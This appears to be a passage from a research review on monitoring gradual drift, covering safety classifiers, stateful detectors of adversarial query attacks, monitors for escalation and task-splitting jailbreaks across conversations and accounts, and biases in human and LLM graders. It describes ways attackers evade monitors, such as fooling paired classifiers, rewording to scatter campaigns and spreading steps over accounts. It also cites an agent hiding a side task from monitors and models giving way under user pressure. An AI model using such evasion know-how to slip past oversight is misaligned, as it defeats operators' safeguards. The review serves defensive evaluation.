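The limit falsely flags 5% of clean prompts by design, and two such checks together could flag nearly 10%. Leong recommends responding to sustained disagreement between the scores, which means monitoring their difference as another stream.

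General-purpose language models did better on this point under the simple rule of flagging prompts that the second model scored as unsafe and DeBERTa didn't. OpenAI's inexpensive GPT-4o mini caught 41 of the 49 prompts and wrongly scored 7 of 1,000 harmless ones as unsafe. GPT-5.1 caught 46, with 6 false positives. When the 49 prompts were in Spanish, GPT-4o mini caught only 31.

Disagreement disappears if an attacker fools both classifiers. In one test, the attacker had full access to two versions of the same model. Both versions had originally scored 13 prompts as unsafe, and after the attack both scored 6 of those as safe. Natural drift could also fool both classifiers if they learned from similar data and share a weakness.

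The second classifier can also stop producing scores without any error message. Reasoning models generate hidden intermediate text before they answer, so a strict limit on output length can leave the visible answer empty. With a limit of 16 tokens (word fragments), three reasoning models returned no valid score for any of 100 prompts. OpenAI's o3 needed a limit of 46 tokens to give valid answers to half of the simple harmless prompts, and 117 tokens to do so for harmful prompts with suffixes. At a limit between those values, most of the missing scores would be for the harmful prompts, and software that records a missing score as safe would hide the problem. The experiment didn't establish whether harmfulness or length caused the difference.

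### Monitors that look for near-identical queries

Other monitors compare the inputs themselves. An attacker who can only query a classifier may need to send thousands of nearly identical inputs to find a small change that alters the verdict. Each input can look ordinary, but legitimate users rarely send so many near-copies.

Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019), in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, built an early monitor of this kind for image classifiers. A neural network converts each image into a short list of numbers, so that slightly rotated or brightened copies stay close together. The monitor stores each account's recent images and uses these numbers to calculate the average distance from each new image to the 50 most similar stored ones. It flags the new image if that average is below a threshold, which the researchers set so that 0.1% of ordinary training images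 arriving in random order would be flagged.

Two standard attacks still succeeded every time, but they triggered an average of 6,377 and 288 detections respectively. If the operator closes an account after each detection, the attacker needs hundreds or thousands of accounts to get one image misclassified. The attacks took about 325,000 and 14,700 queries, so the monitor flagged roughly one query in 51. It couldn't have flagged more, because it needs 50 stored images for a comparison and clears its store after each detection.

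Li, Shan and colleagues (2020) designed Blacklight, a faster monitor that compares queries from all accounts. Blacklight reduces each image to 50 codes, calculated from short stretches of pixels with a secret random value, and flags an image that shares more than 25 codes with any earlier one. It detected most attacks within 2 to 7 queries, although one type took 19 to 48, and flagged fewer than 0.1% of ordinary images.

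On the same set of images, Blacklight flagged between 69% and nearly 100% of attack queries, while the earlier monitor flagged less than 2%, mostly because it could flag at most one query in every 51. That limit is acceptable if closing an account stops the attack, but not if the attacker continues from another account. When the operator rejected flagged queries but took no other action, no attack on Blacklight succeeded within 100,000 queries, while 78% to 100% of attacks succeeded against the earlier monitor.

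Both designs look for queries that stay close together, so they aren't general drift detectors and could miss a stream of varied items whose average slowly moves. Chen and colleagues also point out that their monitor can't detect an attacker who prepares the final input on a different model without probing the monitored one.

Later research has shown that attackers who adapt to these monitors can evade them. The monitors can also raise false alarms. *Query Provenance Analysis* (2024) notes that harmless queries can be unexpectedly similar, which makes comparisons between individual pairs unstable. For example, frames from a fixed security camera are nearly identical.

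*Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality and Robust Similarity* (Lee, Fang and Chang, 2026) adds a second stage to reduce these false alarms. The first stage collects similar queries, and the second checks whether the classifier's scores on them are correlated over time. An attacker chooses each query based on earlier answers, which leaves a pattern in the scores. On sequences that mixed harmless and hostile queries, the two stages together detected up to 100% of attacks with a false-positive rate of at most 6%, compared with 97% detection and a 42% false-positive rate for an existing monitor.

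The 42% false-alarm rate is far above Blacklight's 0.1% on unrelated images. As with the safety classifiers, false-alarm rates depend heavily on which harmless traffic the researchers use. The second stage assumes that scores on ordinary video frames are independent over time. That may not hold, since a camera scene that gradually darkens at dusk would probably produce correlated scores too.

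## Experiments on conversations and task sequences with language models

The monitors in the previous section tracked streams of separate prompts, but messages in a conversation depend on one another, so a hostile user can make every message look ordinary in two ways. In gradual escalation, the user starts with a harmless topic and goes a little further each time, building on the model's last answer. In task splitting, the user divides a harmful goal into parts that each have ordinary uses.

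### Why every step can pass

Suppose that one user in 10,000 has a harmful goal that takes three requests, and that 1% of other users make each of those requests for ordinary reasons. A user who makes one of the requests has only about a 1% chance of having the harmful goal. If ordinary users make the requests independently of one another, the chance rises to 50% after two requests and 99% after all three. A filter that reads only the latest message can't combine this evidence, so its estimate stays at about 1%. If it blocked the request anyway, it would refuse about 100 ordinary users for each harmful one.

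Real requests are rarely independent, because a job or hobby that leads to one of them often leads to the others. If one ordinary user in 1,000 makes all three, a user who does so has only about a 9% chance of being harmful. Reading the whole sequence helps, but it also creates new false alarms.

Escalation is a form of slow drift because the messages keep moving in one direction. A monitor that measures this movement might catch escalation but miss a split task, because the harm in a split task comes from combining its parts, which don't have to move in any direction.

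### Four ways to watch a sequence

| What the monitor does | What it stores | Cost | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rereads all messages so far | The whole conversation | Grows with the square of the conversation's length | Steps in other conversations |
| Reads a running summary and the latest message | A short text | Grows in proportion to length | Details that the summary left out |
| Measures the path of text embeddings | A list of numbers per message, or a few averages | One encoder call per message | Harmful steps that stay close to an ordinary topic |
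| Adds up per-message scores | A running total | One classifier call per message | Messages that are harmful only in combination |

The gap in tokens processed between rereading the whole conversation and reading a summary grows with the length of the conversation. If each message is 200 tokens, a monitor that rereads everything after every message processes 42,000 tokens over 20 messages and about a million over 100. A monitor that reads a 500-token summary plus the latest message processes 14,000 tokens over 20 messages and 70,000 over 100, not counting the tokens used to write the summaries.

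Adding up scores takes little computation, but a single conversation may be too short for this method to detect drift. If the operator wants false alarms in at most 1% of harmless conversations, the log evidence must reach ln 100, or about 4.6, by the betting argument described earlier. A task split into seven requests provides that much evidence on average only if each request scores about 1.15 standard deviations above normal.

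### Reading the whole conversation

*Monitoring Decomposition Attacks with Lightweight Sequential Monitors*, a study from the ICLR 2026 machine-learning conference, introduced DecomposedHarm, a collection of 4,634 tasks, each with a version split into harmless-looking parts. The tasks include question answering, image generation and tasks for agents, which are language models that act through tools such as email and web search. Without a monitor, the split tasks succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-4o 87% of the time on average.

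The researchers then added a small language model that re-evaluates all the requests so far after each new one. With a carefully written prompt, this defense succeeded 93% of the time. It outperformed Llama Guard 4 and OpenAI's o3-mini, and cut cost by 90% and latency by 50%. The study calls the defense "surprisingly easy" and describes the monitor as robust even when attackers mix in many random tasks.

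A high success rate doesn't by itself show that a monitor is usable, since one that flagged every conversation would score 100%. Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, tested nine prompts from the ICLR study, along with other monitors, on agent tasks from the same collection. They used 582 harmful tasks and 583 harmless ones, and made a second version of each harmful task with unrelated requests mixed in. Each monitor could flag at most 10% of the harmless conversations.

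They also checked the timing of the first flag. A flag counted as well timed if it came after the agent had committed to its first harmful step and no later than the action that achieved the overall goal. These are the results with Google's Gemma 4 as the monitor:

| What the monitor read and judged | Harmful conversations flagged | First flag well timed |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's latest message alone | 78% | 33% |
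| Everything so far, judging the intent of the tasks | 96% | 17% |
| Everything so far, judging the agent's latest action | 94% | 43% |
| Quotes that another model call picked from the history | 93% | 50% |
| User messages and tool outputs so far, with the ICLR study's basic prompt | 94% | 14% |

Reading the whole history improved the ranking of harmful above harmless conversations for all nine models that ran both versions. But the monitor that read only the latest message still caught 78%, much more than the argument that each part looks harmless on its own would suggest. This is probably because it read the agent's messages rather than the user's. Even if every request looks innocent, the agent may describe a plainly harmful action while carrying it out, and the monitor needs to flag only one such message.

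With four of the nine ICLR prompts, Gemma gave the maximum score to between 10% and 31% of the harmless conversations, so no threshold could meet the 10% limit. Qwen3.6, a Chinese open-weight model, had this problem with two of the nine. A 10% limit is already loose for a service with many users. With a 2% limit, Gemma had no usable threshold for five of the six combinations of main monitor and attack type.

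Mixing in unrelated tasks reduced detection only slightly. When Pramod and colleagues inserted a harmless request into each gap between harmful ones with 50% probability, the share of harmful conversations that Gemma flagged fell by 1 to 5 percentage points. This supports the ICLR study's claim of robustness, at least for that amount of mixing.

Most of the badly timed flags came too early. Of 21 early flags the researchers examined, 18 were on preparation, such as drafting a deceptive message that the agent hadn't yet sent. Two were on steps that were already harmful, and one was a mistake. An operator might want a warning during preparation, so the timing figures understate how useful these monitors are. But the figures may be optimistic, because the researchers chose the thresholds on the same harmless conversations they used to measure false alarms. Setting thresholds on separate data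 lowered Gemma's well-timed share by about 12 percentage points on average.

A monitor that judges the intent of a whole conversation also flags conversations in which no harm occurs. In one test, the agent refused at the first harmful step, but the monitor still flagged 82% to 99% of these conversations with nine models. These flags are false alarms if the operator only wants to stop harmful actions, but not if the operator wants to identify people who attempt them.

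What the monitor judged mattered even more when the hostile instruction came from an email or web page that the agent read. The harmless conversations in this test contained the same instruction, but the agent ignored it. A monitor that judged the intent of the whole conversation so far did little better than guessing, while one that read the same history but judged only the agent's latest action caught nearly all the attacks.

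### Shorter records of the conversation

The evidence on running summaries is indirect and comes from a monitor that judged extracted quotes. With Gemma, this monitor did about as well as those that read the full history, but with Qwen3.6 it flagged 86% of harmful conversations, compared with 95% for the full-history monitor that judged actions. Extracting quotes also saves little reading, because the model that picks them rereads the whole history at every step.

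A summary can cause false alarms as well as lose evidence. Pramod and colleagues also tried a monitor in which one model call summarized the untrusted content for a second call, which gave the verdict. About a quarter of harmless conversations received the maximum score. According to a follow-up check, most of these false alarms occurred because the summary had biased the second call toward suspicion.

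A monitor can also keep a record of suspicion instead of events. Pramod and colleagues cite an experiment by Hills and colleagues in which an agent spread a hidden side task over several proposed code changes. Monitors that were shown more history missed the side task, but a monitor that tracked how suspicion built up caught it.

### The path of a conversation

A text embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text, and similar texts have embeddings that are close together. The embeddings of successive messages form a path, and a monitor can measure the path's length, speed and direction without interpreting any message.

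In *PsychoPass*, a working paper from the Indian Institute of Management Bangalore, Ozmen and Majumdar (2026) tested whether such measurements give early warning of an attack. They generated 7,525 conversations of at most eight turns (a turn is one user message and one reply), in which one language model tried to lead another toward a harmful answer by gradual escalation. About 70% of the attacks succeeded.

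A simple classifier that used the path measurements separated successful attacks from failed ones with an AUROC of 0.99. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen successful attack scores higher than a randomly chosen failed one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. But most of this result came from differences in conversation length. Failed attacks always ran to the eight-turn limit, while successful ones ended after 3.3 turns on average. Removing the number of turns from the data didn't fix this, because a longer conversation also has a longer path.

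When Ozmen and Majumdar compared only the first six turns of conversations that lasted at least that long, the AUROC fell to between 0.65 and 0.70. With only the first two turns, it was 0.61. Llama Guard 4, which judges content, scored 0.57 on six turns and 0.49 on four. The path therefore carries some early information that a content filter misses, but not enough for an operator to act on alone, because at the standard threshold only about 30% of the conversations that the classifier flagged from their first six turns were successful attacks.

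The six-turn comparison also omits most of the successful attacks. It includes all the failures but only about 640 of the roughly 5,200 successes, because the rest ended sooner. Every conversation in the study was an attack, so the results can't show how often the monitor would flag ordinary users. A teacher who moves step by step from an easy topic to a hard one, for example, might produce a similar path.

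Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *HoloAegis*, tested a simpler path monitor on 496 conversations. It keeps two moving averages of the embeddings, one fast and one slow, and measures the gap between them. Its AUROC for detecting attacks was 0.73, versus 0.66 for a monitor that used only the last turn, but the confidence intervals overlapped. Both averages follow the conversation, so, like a moving reference set, this design can miss a slow drift.

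### Predicting when a model will give way

Models can also drift under pressure from users. Li, Krishnan and Padman (2025), in *Time-to-Inconsistency*, studied this with survival analysis, a set of methods for analyzing how long it takes for an event to occur. The central quantity is the hazard, here the chance that a model gives its first wrong answer at a particular turn if it has answered correctly until then. If the hazard were 15% at every turn, a model would have a 27% chance of completing eight turns without a wrong answer.

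The data covered nine models and 36,951 turns. In each conversation, the model first answered an academic question correctly, then received up to eight messages that challenged the answer, for example by claiming that experts disagreed. The researchers used embeddings to measure how much each message differed from the previous one, and summed these differences to get the conversation's cumulative drift.

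Abrupt changes between messages were associated with a much higher hazard. The results for cumulative drift conflict. In the main statistical models, more cumulative drift was associated with a lower hazard, which the paper interprets as a sign that language models adapt. But in another analysis in the paper, conversations in the top quarter for cumulative drift typically failed after 4.2 turns, while low-risk ones usually lasted almost to the eight-turn limit. Cumulative drift can only grow as a conversation continues, so longer conversations will tend to have more of it even if it doesn't protect the model. That could explain the lower hazard in the main models, but not the early failures in the other analysis.

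The researchers also turned one of their models into a monitor that estimates the chance of failure within the next two turns. They tested it on 140 recorded conversations, 88 of which ended in a wrong answer.

| Monitor | Alert before failure | Alert in conversations that never failed |
|---|---|---|
| Survival model | 76% | 19% |
| Simple limit on drift | 62% | 32% |

The median warning time was two turns. About 87% of the conversations with an alert from the survival model went on to fail, partly because most conversations in this test failed. If only 1% of conversations failed, and the alert rates among failing and non-failing conversations stayed the same, the figure would be about 4%.

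### Dialogues without a clean baseline

A conversation may have no normal period to use as a reference set, as Şenol found in *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026). Three language models each had 30 dialogues of 100 turns, in which they had to track something that changed at every turn, such as a budget or the stock in several warehouses, and answer a question with an exact answer. The difficulty changed on a schedule in 18 of each model's dialogues and stayed constant in the other 12.

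When the models worked from the full conversation history, their accuracy fell from about 60% in the first five turns to about 10% after turn 20. It fell even in dialogues where the questions stayed easy, so the level dialogues, which were meant to provide the monitors' baseline, contained the same decline. With accuracy as the signal, most versions of the monitor had no threshold that kept false alarms within the 5% target. With other signals, the monitors detected at most 11% of the scheduled changes within 33 turns.

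Some of these signals were misleading. For GPT-4o-mini, accuracy fell from 61% to 8% over the dialogue, while the similarity between repeated answers to the same question rose from 0.94 to 0.98. A model that has adopted a wrong figure can keep reasoning from it consistently, so a monitor that checks for erratic answers does not detect the error.

Şenol then replaced the history with a short, exact summary of the current state, written by a separate program. Averaged over all types of dialogue, accuracy after turn 20 was now between 65% and 71%, so the scheduled changes in difficulty became visible. This result is encouraging for designs that use running summaries, but a summary written by a language model would contain errors that this one didn't.

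Even without the collapse, the monitors did poorly on the two models that Şenol had reserved for the final test:

| Monitor | Changing dialogues detected | Level dialogues flagged |
|---|---|---|
| CUSUM on accuracy, Llama-3 70B | 6 of 18 | – |
| CUSUM on accuracy, Gemma 3 12B | 1 of 18 | – |
| Simple limit on coherence, Llama-3 70B | 11 of 18 | 6 of 12 |
| Simple limit on coherence, Gemma 3 12B | 16 of 18 | 3 of 12 |

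Coherence here means that consecutive steps in a model's reasoning don't contradict each other. With Llama, the simple rule flagged 61% of the dialogues that changed and 50% of those that didn't, so an alarm was very weak evidence of change.

The low CUSUM figures partly result from how Şenol set up the monitor. It couldn't raise an alarm before turn 40, although some dialogues changed at turn 34. A later version compared each answer with the first 30 turns and detected 14 of 18 changing dialogues with Llama and 15 of 18 with Gemma. However, it also flagged 3 of Llama's 12 level dialogues, and it still needed the correct answers, which a deployed monitor usually doesn't have. When it used coherence instead, it detected only 5 of the changing dialogues with Llama and 8 with Gemma.

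A single dialogue also contains too little data. If a monitor averages W answers from each of m dialogues, the smallest drop in accuracy that it can detect 80% of the time, with a 5% chance of a false alarm, is about

(1.64σ₀ + 0.84σ₁)/√(mW)

Here σ₀ and σ₁ are the standard deviations of a single answer, scored as right or wrong, before and after the drop. With a starting accuracy of 80% and W = 20, the smallest detectable drop is 24 percentage points for one dialogue, 10 points for six dialogues and 5 points for 18 dialogues. Checking after every turn requires a stricter limit, which raises these figures to 38, 15 and 9 points. The drops in Şenol's data were between 10 and 30 points.

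Pooling six dialogues let CUSUM detect every scheduled pattern of change in both models, but one of the four groups of level dialogues also triggered an alarm. Pooling works when many conversations deteriorate together, as they might after a faulty model update. It would be much less useful against one hostile conversation, because the ordinary ones would dilute the evidence.

A monitor that is itself a language model might also lose track of a very long transcript, as Şenol's models did. But spotting a harmful plan is a different task from bookkeeping, and stronger models than the three in this study may do better.

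### Steps spread over sessions and accounts

A monitor that reads a whole conversation can still miss an attack whose steps are spread over several conversations, and attackers in reported campaigns have spread their work in this way. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) tested this with cybersecurity exercises in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*. At modest false-alarm rates, a monitor that read one agent's context at a time caught nearly all the split tasks that stayed within a single context, but only about 20% of those spread over separate contexts.

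Their alternative combines embeddings with accumulated scores. It groups similar requests from all accounts, keeps the suspicious ones in each group and adds up the highest scores. If the total passes a limit, a language model reads the related requests together and decides whether they belong to one campaign. Most requests never reach this stage, so the method adds almost no delay for about 99% of traffic.

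Brown and colleagues hid the attacks in simulated traffic with either 10 or 100 times as many harmless conversations as harmful ones.

| Harmless conversations per harmful one | Monitor | Campaigns caught | Harmless conversations refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | One context at a time | 75% | 2.7% |
| 10 | Across accounts | 81–87% | 2.4–3.1% |
| 100 | One context at a time | 55% | 1.5% |
| 100 | Across accounts | 66% | 1.5% |

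The monitor that reads one context at a time did much better here than the earlier 20% would suggest. This may be because a campaign counted as caught if the monitor refused any of its requests, so the monitor had many chances to catch each campaign. The attacker could still have completed several steps before the first refusal.

The false alarms would be a serious problem at scale. At a false-alarm rate of 1.5%, a service with a million harmless conversations a day would refuse about 15,000 of them and still miss a third of the campaigns. Harmful conversations are also likely to be much rarer than one in 100 on a large service, and the advantage of monitoring across accounts shrank as harmless traffic grew.

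Six testers with full knowledge of the monitor then attacked successive versions of it for two months. They found that rewording requests could scatter one campaign over several groups, which delayed review. Ambiguous requests could also stay in a group's memory too long and cause false alarms. Brown and colleagues changed the design to compare each request with several related groups and remove duplicates, but they acknowledge that a determined attacker can still hide evidence.

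In the same exercise, the monitor flagged harmful requests more often as related activity built up in other sessions. Within a single conversation, the flagging rate stopped rising after the first few thousand tokens. A monitor of this kind has only one operator's records, so it can't connect steps that someone divides among competing services.

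## Experiments on human and automated graders when the work changes gradually

Grades given over a long series of work can stop tracking quality in two ways. Recent work can shift the grader's standard, so that the same essay would earn a different mark in June than in January. Similarly, a monitor that rereads earlier messages may judge the latest one differently because of them. The standard can also stay fixed while the work drifts toward something the grader overrates, such as length. In both cases, each mark can look reasonable beside the ones before it. Grading each item with no memory of the others keeps the standard from shifting, but the work can still drift.

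### People widen a category as its members become rare

*Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment* (Levari, Gilbert and colleagues, 2018) describes experiments in which people judged whether each item belonged to a category while members of the category became rarer. After a few exclusions, the seven studies had 342 participants, all Harvard students.

In the basic version, 21 people saw 1,000 dots, one at a time, ranging from very purple to very blue. They pressed a key to say whether each dot was blue. For some participants, half of the dots came from the blue end of the range throughout. For the others, that share began to fall after 200 dots and reached 6% after 350. By the last 200 dots, these participants called some dots blue that they had earlier called not blue. The other group's answers barely changed.

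The later studies varied the instructions, the speed and direction of the change, and the kind of item:

| What people judged | Participants | Share of target items | Coefficient (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dots | 21 | 50% to 6% | 12.5 (8.9 to 16.1) |
| Dots, after a warning that blue would become rare | 39 | 50% to 6% | 21.7 (17.8 to 25.8) |
| Dots, no special instruction | 91 in this and the next two rows | 50% to 6% | 22.0 (18.4 to 25.5) |
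| Dots, told to stay consistent | | 50% to 6% | 27.8 (23.7 to 31.9) |
| Dots, told to stay consistent and offered money | | 50% to 6% | 15.3 (12.1 to 18.4) |
| Dots, gradual change | 37 in this and the next row | 50% to 6% | 15.9 (11.6 to 20.4) |
| Dots, abrupt change | | 50% to 6% | 15.3 (11.0 to 19.5) |
| Dots, with blue becoming common | 22 | 6% to 50% | −8.1 (−12.3 to −4.1) |
| Faces, threatening or not | 48 | 50% to 6% | 4.8 (3.1 to 6.5) |
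| Research proposals, ethical or not | 84 | 33% to 4% | 5.1 (3.1 to 7.1) |

The participant numbers include the groups that saw a stable mix. The coefficients come from a statistical model that compares how judgments changed over time in the two groups, and a coefficient of zero would mean no difference. They can't be converted directly into a number of misjudged items, and the values for dots, faces and proposals aren't comparable.

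Offering money for consistency seems to have reduced the shift without removing it. The incentive was weak, though, since only the five most consistent people would receive $10 each. Telling people to be consistent without offering money didn't help.

In the last study, participants played the part of an ethics committee and judged 240 short research proposals. As clearly unethical proposals became rare, people rejected more of the ambiguous ones. One ambiguous proposal was to give people a plant, tell them it relieved itching when it caused itching, and record their reaction.

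The speed of the change made no measurable difference. The gradual and abrupt groups differed by 0.7 (interval −4.0 to 5.3), but the study was too small to rule out a modest effect. Still, the result suggests that people's standards follow the recent mix of items whether that mix changes slowly or suddenly.

When blue dots became more common, people called fewer dots blue, and this is the most relevant case for slow drift. A grader who behaves this way will start to pass borderline work as bad work becomes more common, so the number of rejections will understate the decline. If the work improves instead, the grader will reject work that used to pass, and the number of rejections will understate the improvement. Levari and colleagues suggest that this could make people who work on a social problem overlook their own success.

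One explanation is range-frequency theory, which assumes that people judge an item partly by its position between the extremes and partly by its rank among recent items. Suppose that dots run from 0 (purple) to 1 (blue), and that a person calls a dot blue if the average of its position and rank is above 0.5. When the colors are evenly spread, a dot at 0.4 has a position of 0.4 and a rank of 0.4, so the person does not call it blue. Once 94% of dots come from the purple half, the same dot is bluer than about 75% of recent dots. Its average rises to 0.58, and the person now calls it blue. The boundary has moved from 0.5 to about 0.35.

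In *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change*, Albrecht and Spektor (2025) report that Levari later tested this explanation by also stretching the range of the rare category, so that ambiguous items kept their relative position. The concept then widened less or not at all. They also cite evidence that the effect isn't universal. In judgments of body size, for example, it appeared for women's bodies but not for thin male bodies.

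### Feedback can reverse the shift

The opposite shift mentioned earlier is the low-prevalence effect, in which people become more reluctant to report rare targets. *How one block of trials influences the next*, a study of decisions about skin lesions, gives the example of breast cancer screening, where cancer is present in perhaps 0.5% of images.

Feedback may explain much of the difference. According to Albrecht and Spektor, a 2021 study by Lyu and colleagues found that people widen a rare category mainly when nobody tells them the correct answers, and that feedback can produce the opposite shift.

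This makes sense if feedback teaches people how rare the target is. When 6% of dots are blue and 94% are purple, a person makes the fewest errors by calling an ambiguous dot blue only if its appearance is at least about 16 times as likely for a blue dot as for a purple one. Without feedback, a person can still compare each dot with recent ones but never learns which ambiguous dots counted as blue.

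Researchers have used feedback to make people less likely to miss rare targets. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, a meta-analysis, describes experiments in which short blocks with many targets and accurate feedback came between longer blocks with few targets and no feedback. People remained more willing to report a target when the longer blocks resumed. In another experiment, falsely telling people that some of their correct "no target" answers were misses had a similar effect. People's standard for reporting a target can therefore shift with their beliefs about the mix of items, even if the mix stays the same.

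Two teams of human reviewers could therefore respond to the same change in opposite ways. If violations become rare, a team that never learns the outcome of its decisions may reject more borderline items, while a team that gets regular corrections may reject fewer.

### Misconduct that develops gradually

The experiments that most directly address slow drift in human judgment are the least reliable. In *When misconduct goes unnoticed*, Gino and Bazerman (2009) tested whether people accept cheating more readily if it grows in small steps.

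In the first experiment, 76 people looked at pictures of a jar that held about $10 in pennies, each with someone's estimate of the amount. To approve an estimate, they had to sign a statement that they honestly believed it was within 10% of the truth. For half of the participants, the estimates stayed near $10 for ten rounds and then jumped to $14. For the other half, they rose by about 40 cents a round until they reached $14. Both groups saw the same estimates in the last six rounds. The group that had seen the gradual rise approved 52% of them, and the group that had seen the jump approved 24%.

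Participants who approved a false estimate may still have noticed the exaggeration. They earned 4% of every estimate they approved and faced a 10% chance of a check, with a $5 penalty if the estimate was too far off. Approving a false $14 estimate therefore earned them 56 cents against an average penalty of 50 cents, so even someone who knew it was false would gain by approving it.

A second experiment, with 74 people, addressed this by paying participants for accurate estimates of their own after 12 rounds of approvals. The gradual group's estimates averaged $11.14 and the abrupt group's $10.23. The difference is less than a quarter of the $4 exaggeration, which suggests that most of the gradual group's approvals didn't come from a changed view of how much was in the jar.

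Bazerman no longer stands by these findings. In a February 2025 statement on Many Co-Authors, a website where Gino's co-authors describe where their data came from, Bazerman reports taking part in a direct replication of a representative study from the paper. The replication didn't confirm the original result. According to Bazerman's entry, Gino was involved in collecting the data for all four of the paper's studies, and Bazerman never had the raw data and doesn't have the data needed to reproduce the results.

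Gino has been accused of fabricating data in four other studies and denies it. Those studies appeared in papers published between 2012 and 2020, according to Behavioral Scientist's *Harvard Professor Under Scrutiny for Alleged Data Fraud*, so none of them comes from the 2009 paper. Harvard revoked Gino's tenure in 2025. In November 2026 a federal judge ruled for the university on all eight claims in Gino's lawsuit, as Chavez (2026) reports in *Federal Judge Dismisses Former HBS Professor Francesca Gino’s Claims, Averting Trial*. Gino has since asked the judge to reconsider one of the claims, according to Chavez and Devine Guzmán (2026) in *Former HBS Professor Francesca Gino Asks Court to Reconsider Ruling*.

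*Why financial executives do bad things*, a separate study of financial reporting, also gives little support to the idea. Executives were willing to misreport earnings when the chief financial officer set a friendly, relaxed tone, whether or not the misreporting had developed gradually. Auditors who evaluated the executives' decisions didn't react to the gradual build-up either.

These results leave little evidence that gradual change is harder for people to notice than sudden change, though the idea is plausible. They also don't show that people are good at noticing gradual misconduct. There is much better evidence that people's standards follow recent items, but it comes from experiments in which the speed of the change didn't seem to matter.

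### A small network that didn't widen the category

If learning from a sequence generally caused widening, a neural network that processes sequences might show it too. Albrecht and Spektor tested this with a tiny long short-term memory network (LSTM), an older design that carries information forward from earlier inputs. It had a single memory unit and processed sequences of five numbers.

Albrecht and Spektor trained a network to classify numbers between 0 and 1 as low or high. In the main version, high numbers made up half of the first 500 examples and 10% of the next 500. On a test where high numbers were again rare, 99% of the items the network called high were high, but it found only 61% of the high items. Albrecht and Spektor conclude that the network favored the common category, which is the opposite of what people did in the dot experiments. They note that models trained to minimize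 errors generally behave this way.

The network clearly didn't widen the rare category, but the test may not show that it narrowed the category either. About 100 of the 999 test items should have been high, yet the reported results include 161. A likely reason is that the experiment assigned labels partly at random near the middle of the range, which would label about 7% of the low numbers as high and give a total of about 155. If the scoring used those labels, a network with a boundary fixed at exactly 0.5 would classify about 60% of the "high" items as high, almost the same as the reported result.

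Whichever reading is right, results from a network this small are weak evidence about large language models. These models can have thousands of words of earlier work in their context, and researchers have tested directly whether that work changes the marks they give.

### Earlier scores in an LLM judge's context

People's numerical estimates often move toward a number they have just seen, even an irrelevant one. In an experiment by Tversky and Kahneman, people watched a wheel of fortune stop at 10 or 65 and then estimated what percentage of African countries belonged to the United Nations. Those who saw 10 typically answered 25%, while those who saw 65 typically answered 45%. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* tests whether LLM judges have a similar bias.

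Eight models graded 20 fixed texts on a scale from 0 to 5, where a score of 4 or more meant acceptance. Another model had written the texts to be competent but not exceptional. Each judge graded every text under three conditions:

- with only the task, the answer and the grading criteria
- with a note that the text was a revision
- with that note, an attempt number and an earlier score

The earlier score was a random number below 4, so it carried no information about the text. The researchers made 192,000 calls to the models, and about 185,000 returned a usable score.

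| Judge | Change in mean score with the attempt number and earlier score | Change in acceptance rate, percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | −0.71 | −22.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.41 | −14.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −0.27 | −4.4 |
| Llama 3.2, 3B | −0.25 | −3.1 |
| Qwen2.5, 7B | −0.23 | −8.9 |
| Gemma 2, 9B | −0.07 | −5.7 |
| Llama 3.3, 70B | −0.03 | +0.1 |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | −0.01 | +4.2 |

Seven of the eight judges gave lower scores, although two of the drops were very small. The two increases in acceptance could be chance. Model size didn't predict the effect, since the smallest Llama model shifted most and the middle one least. Scores fell by about 0.3 on average for summaries, creative writing and factual answers, but by only 0.05 for code reviews. None of these judges is a current leading model, so the size of the effect may not carry over to newer ones.

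The earlier score may not have caused all of this. In a closer look at one piece of creative writing, GPT-4.1 gave an average mark of 5.00 with no history, 4.80 with the revision note and 4.36 with the full history. An earlier score of 1.0 lowered the mark about as much as one of 3.9, so the judge may have reacted to the implication that the text had already failed rather than to the number. The experiment didn't include a version with the same layout and an irrelevant number, which would have helped to separate the two explanations.

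On a different text, a summary, each extra point in the earlier score did raise GPT-4.1's new score, by about 0.27 points. If every score in a chain depended on the previous one in this way, and the text stayed the same, an error of 1 point in the first score would change the second by 0.27, the third by 0.07 and the fourth by 0.02. An influence of this size would fade, so one earlier score in the context is more likely to cause a single jump than a slow drift.

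Telling the judge to be careful didn't reduce the effect of the history on that summary's score. The history lowered the score by 0.43 with the usual prompt, by 0.63 when the judge was told to analyze each criterion separately before scoring, and by 0.46 when it was explicitly warned to disregard earlier scores. With that warning, though, the size of the earlier score no longer made a difference.

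The same warning worked better on real data from a system that checks marketing messages. People had labeled 441 messages as compliant, prohibited or "drifting," and an older model had labeled about half of them correctly. GPT-4.1 then judged all of them again:

| Messages judged again | Without an earlier label | With a wrong earlier label |
|---|---|---|
| 222 that the older model got wrong | 21.6% correct | 11.3% correct |
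| 219 that the older model got right | 76.3% correct | 68.5% correct |
| The same 219, with a warning to disregard history | 74.4% correct | 74.4% correct |

In the first row, the wrong label was a real mistake by the older model, as it would be in an appeals process. Showing it to the second judge roughly halved the number of corrections. If a reviewer can see the first verdict, a second review is therefore less independent than it looks.

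### Grading a whole class in one conversation

Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Impacts of Histories and Models on LLM Grading*, tested a history longer than one earlier score. They used reports about research papers, written by students in a graduate software engineering course. Grok 4.1 Fast graded 50 reports separately, then all 50 in one conversation in alphabetical order of file name, and then all 50 in another conversation in reverse order. The researchers repeated each version three times and averaged the grades.

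Both continuing conversations produced grades that differed significantly from the separate ones (p < 0.001). Overall grades didn't differ significantly between the two orders (p = 0.15), but the two orders ranked the students differently. Zhou's group measured agreement between rankings with the intraclass correlation, where 1 means perfect consistency. It was 0.53 between the two orders, 0.37 between one order and separate grading, and 0.51 between the other order and separate grading. When Grok graded all 180 reports from the course separately three times, agreement between any two runs was at least 0.67. A student's rank therefore depended partly on which reports came earlier in the conversation.

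Zhou and colleagues describe this as a systematic drift away from human grades, but the evidence for drift is weak. They don't give the size or direction of the shift, and a follow-up analysis found no simple linear pattern. The history could have changed the grades early and then had no further effect.

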